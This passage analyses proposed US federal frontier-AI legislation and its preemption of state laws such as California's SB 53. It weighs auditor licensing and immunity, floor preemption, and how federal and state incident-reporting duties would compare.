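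The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one national rule to spare developers a patchwork of state requirements, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bullock makes the stronger argument that states lack the staff and legal powers to supervise frontier developers. Illinois will require audits that follow "generally accepted" standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because developers pay their own auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal office would license auditors and set minimum requirements. Its proposed budget is $100 million a year, up from $15 million, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

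The draft would also have given auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by models they audited, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. That immunity would have removed one of auditors' few reasons to be strict, unless the federal office supervised them closely.

The case for state action is that states have already passed laws. The draft's transparency rules copy parts of SB 53 almost word for word. In *Reps Trahan Obernolte propose bill to preempt state AI laws*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who complains that the draft would turn the present floor into a "federal ceiling". If the federal office did little, no state could step in for three years. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

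Supporters and critics also disagree about how much state law the draft would override. Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did this when it overturned a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. A state law to protect children from chatbots might then be overridden if developers could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock wants a federal framework but thinks the draft, as written, would do more harm than good, and would prefer to override state law one issue at a time.

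The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and doesn't affect general laws or rules for deployers. California's suit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so it could probably continue. But the state's main response to the Hugging Face attack is to widen SB 53's definition of an incident, and the bill as introduced would probably prevent that.

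On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed to solve this with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal law would survive. Courts or officials would then have to decide which law is more protective. If the federal law required a report within 72 hours but only after actual harm, while California allowed 15 days but included near misses, neither would be stricter overall. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would work better, because a developer could obey both by reporting harm within 72 hours and near misses within 15 days.

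A single national rule is more valuable for audits than for incident reports. Three states with different audit standards could make a developer pay for nearly the same inspection three times, and they may all lack enough experts to check the auditors. Sending an incident report to a second or third office takes very little extra work, and one of those offices may notice something the others missed.
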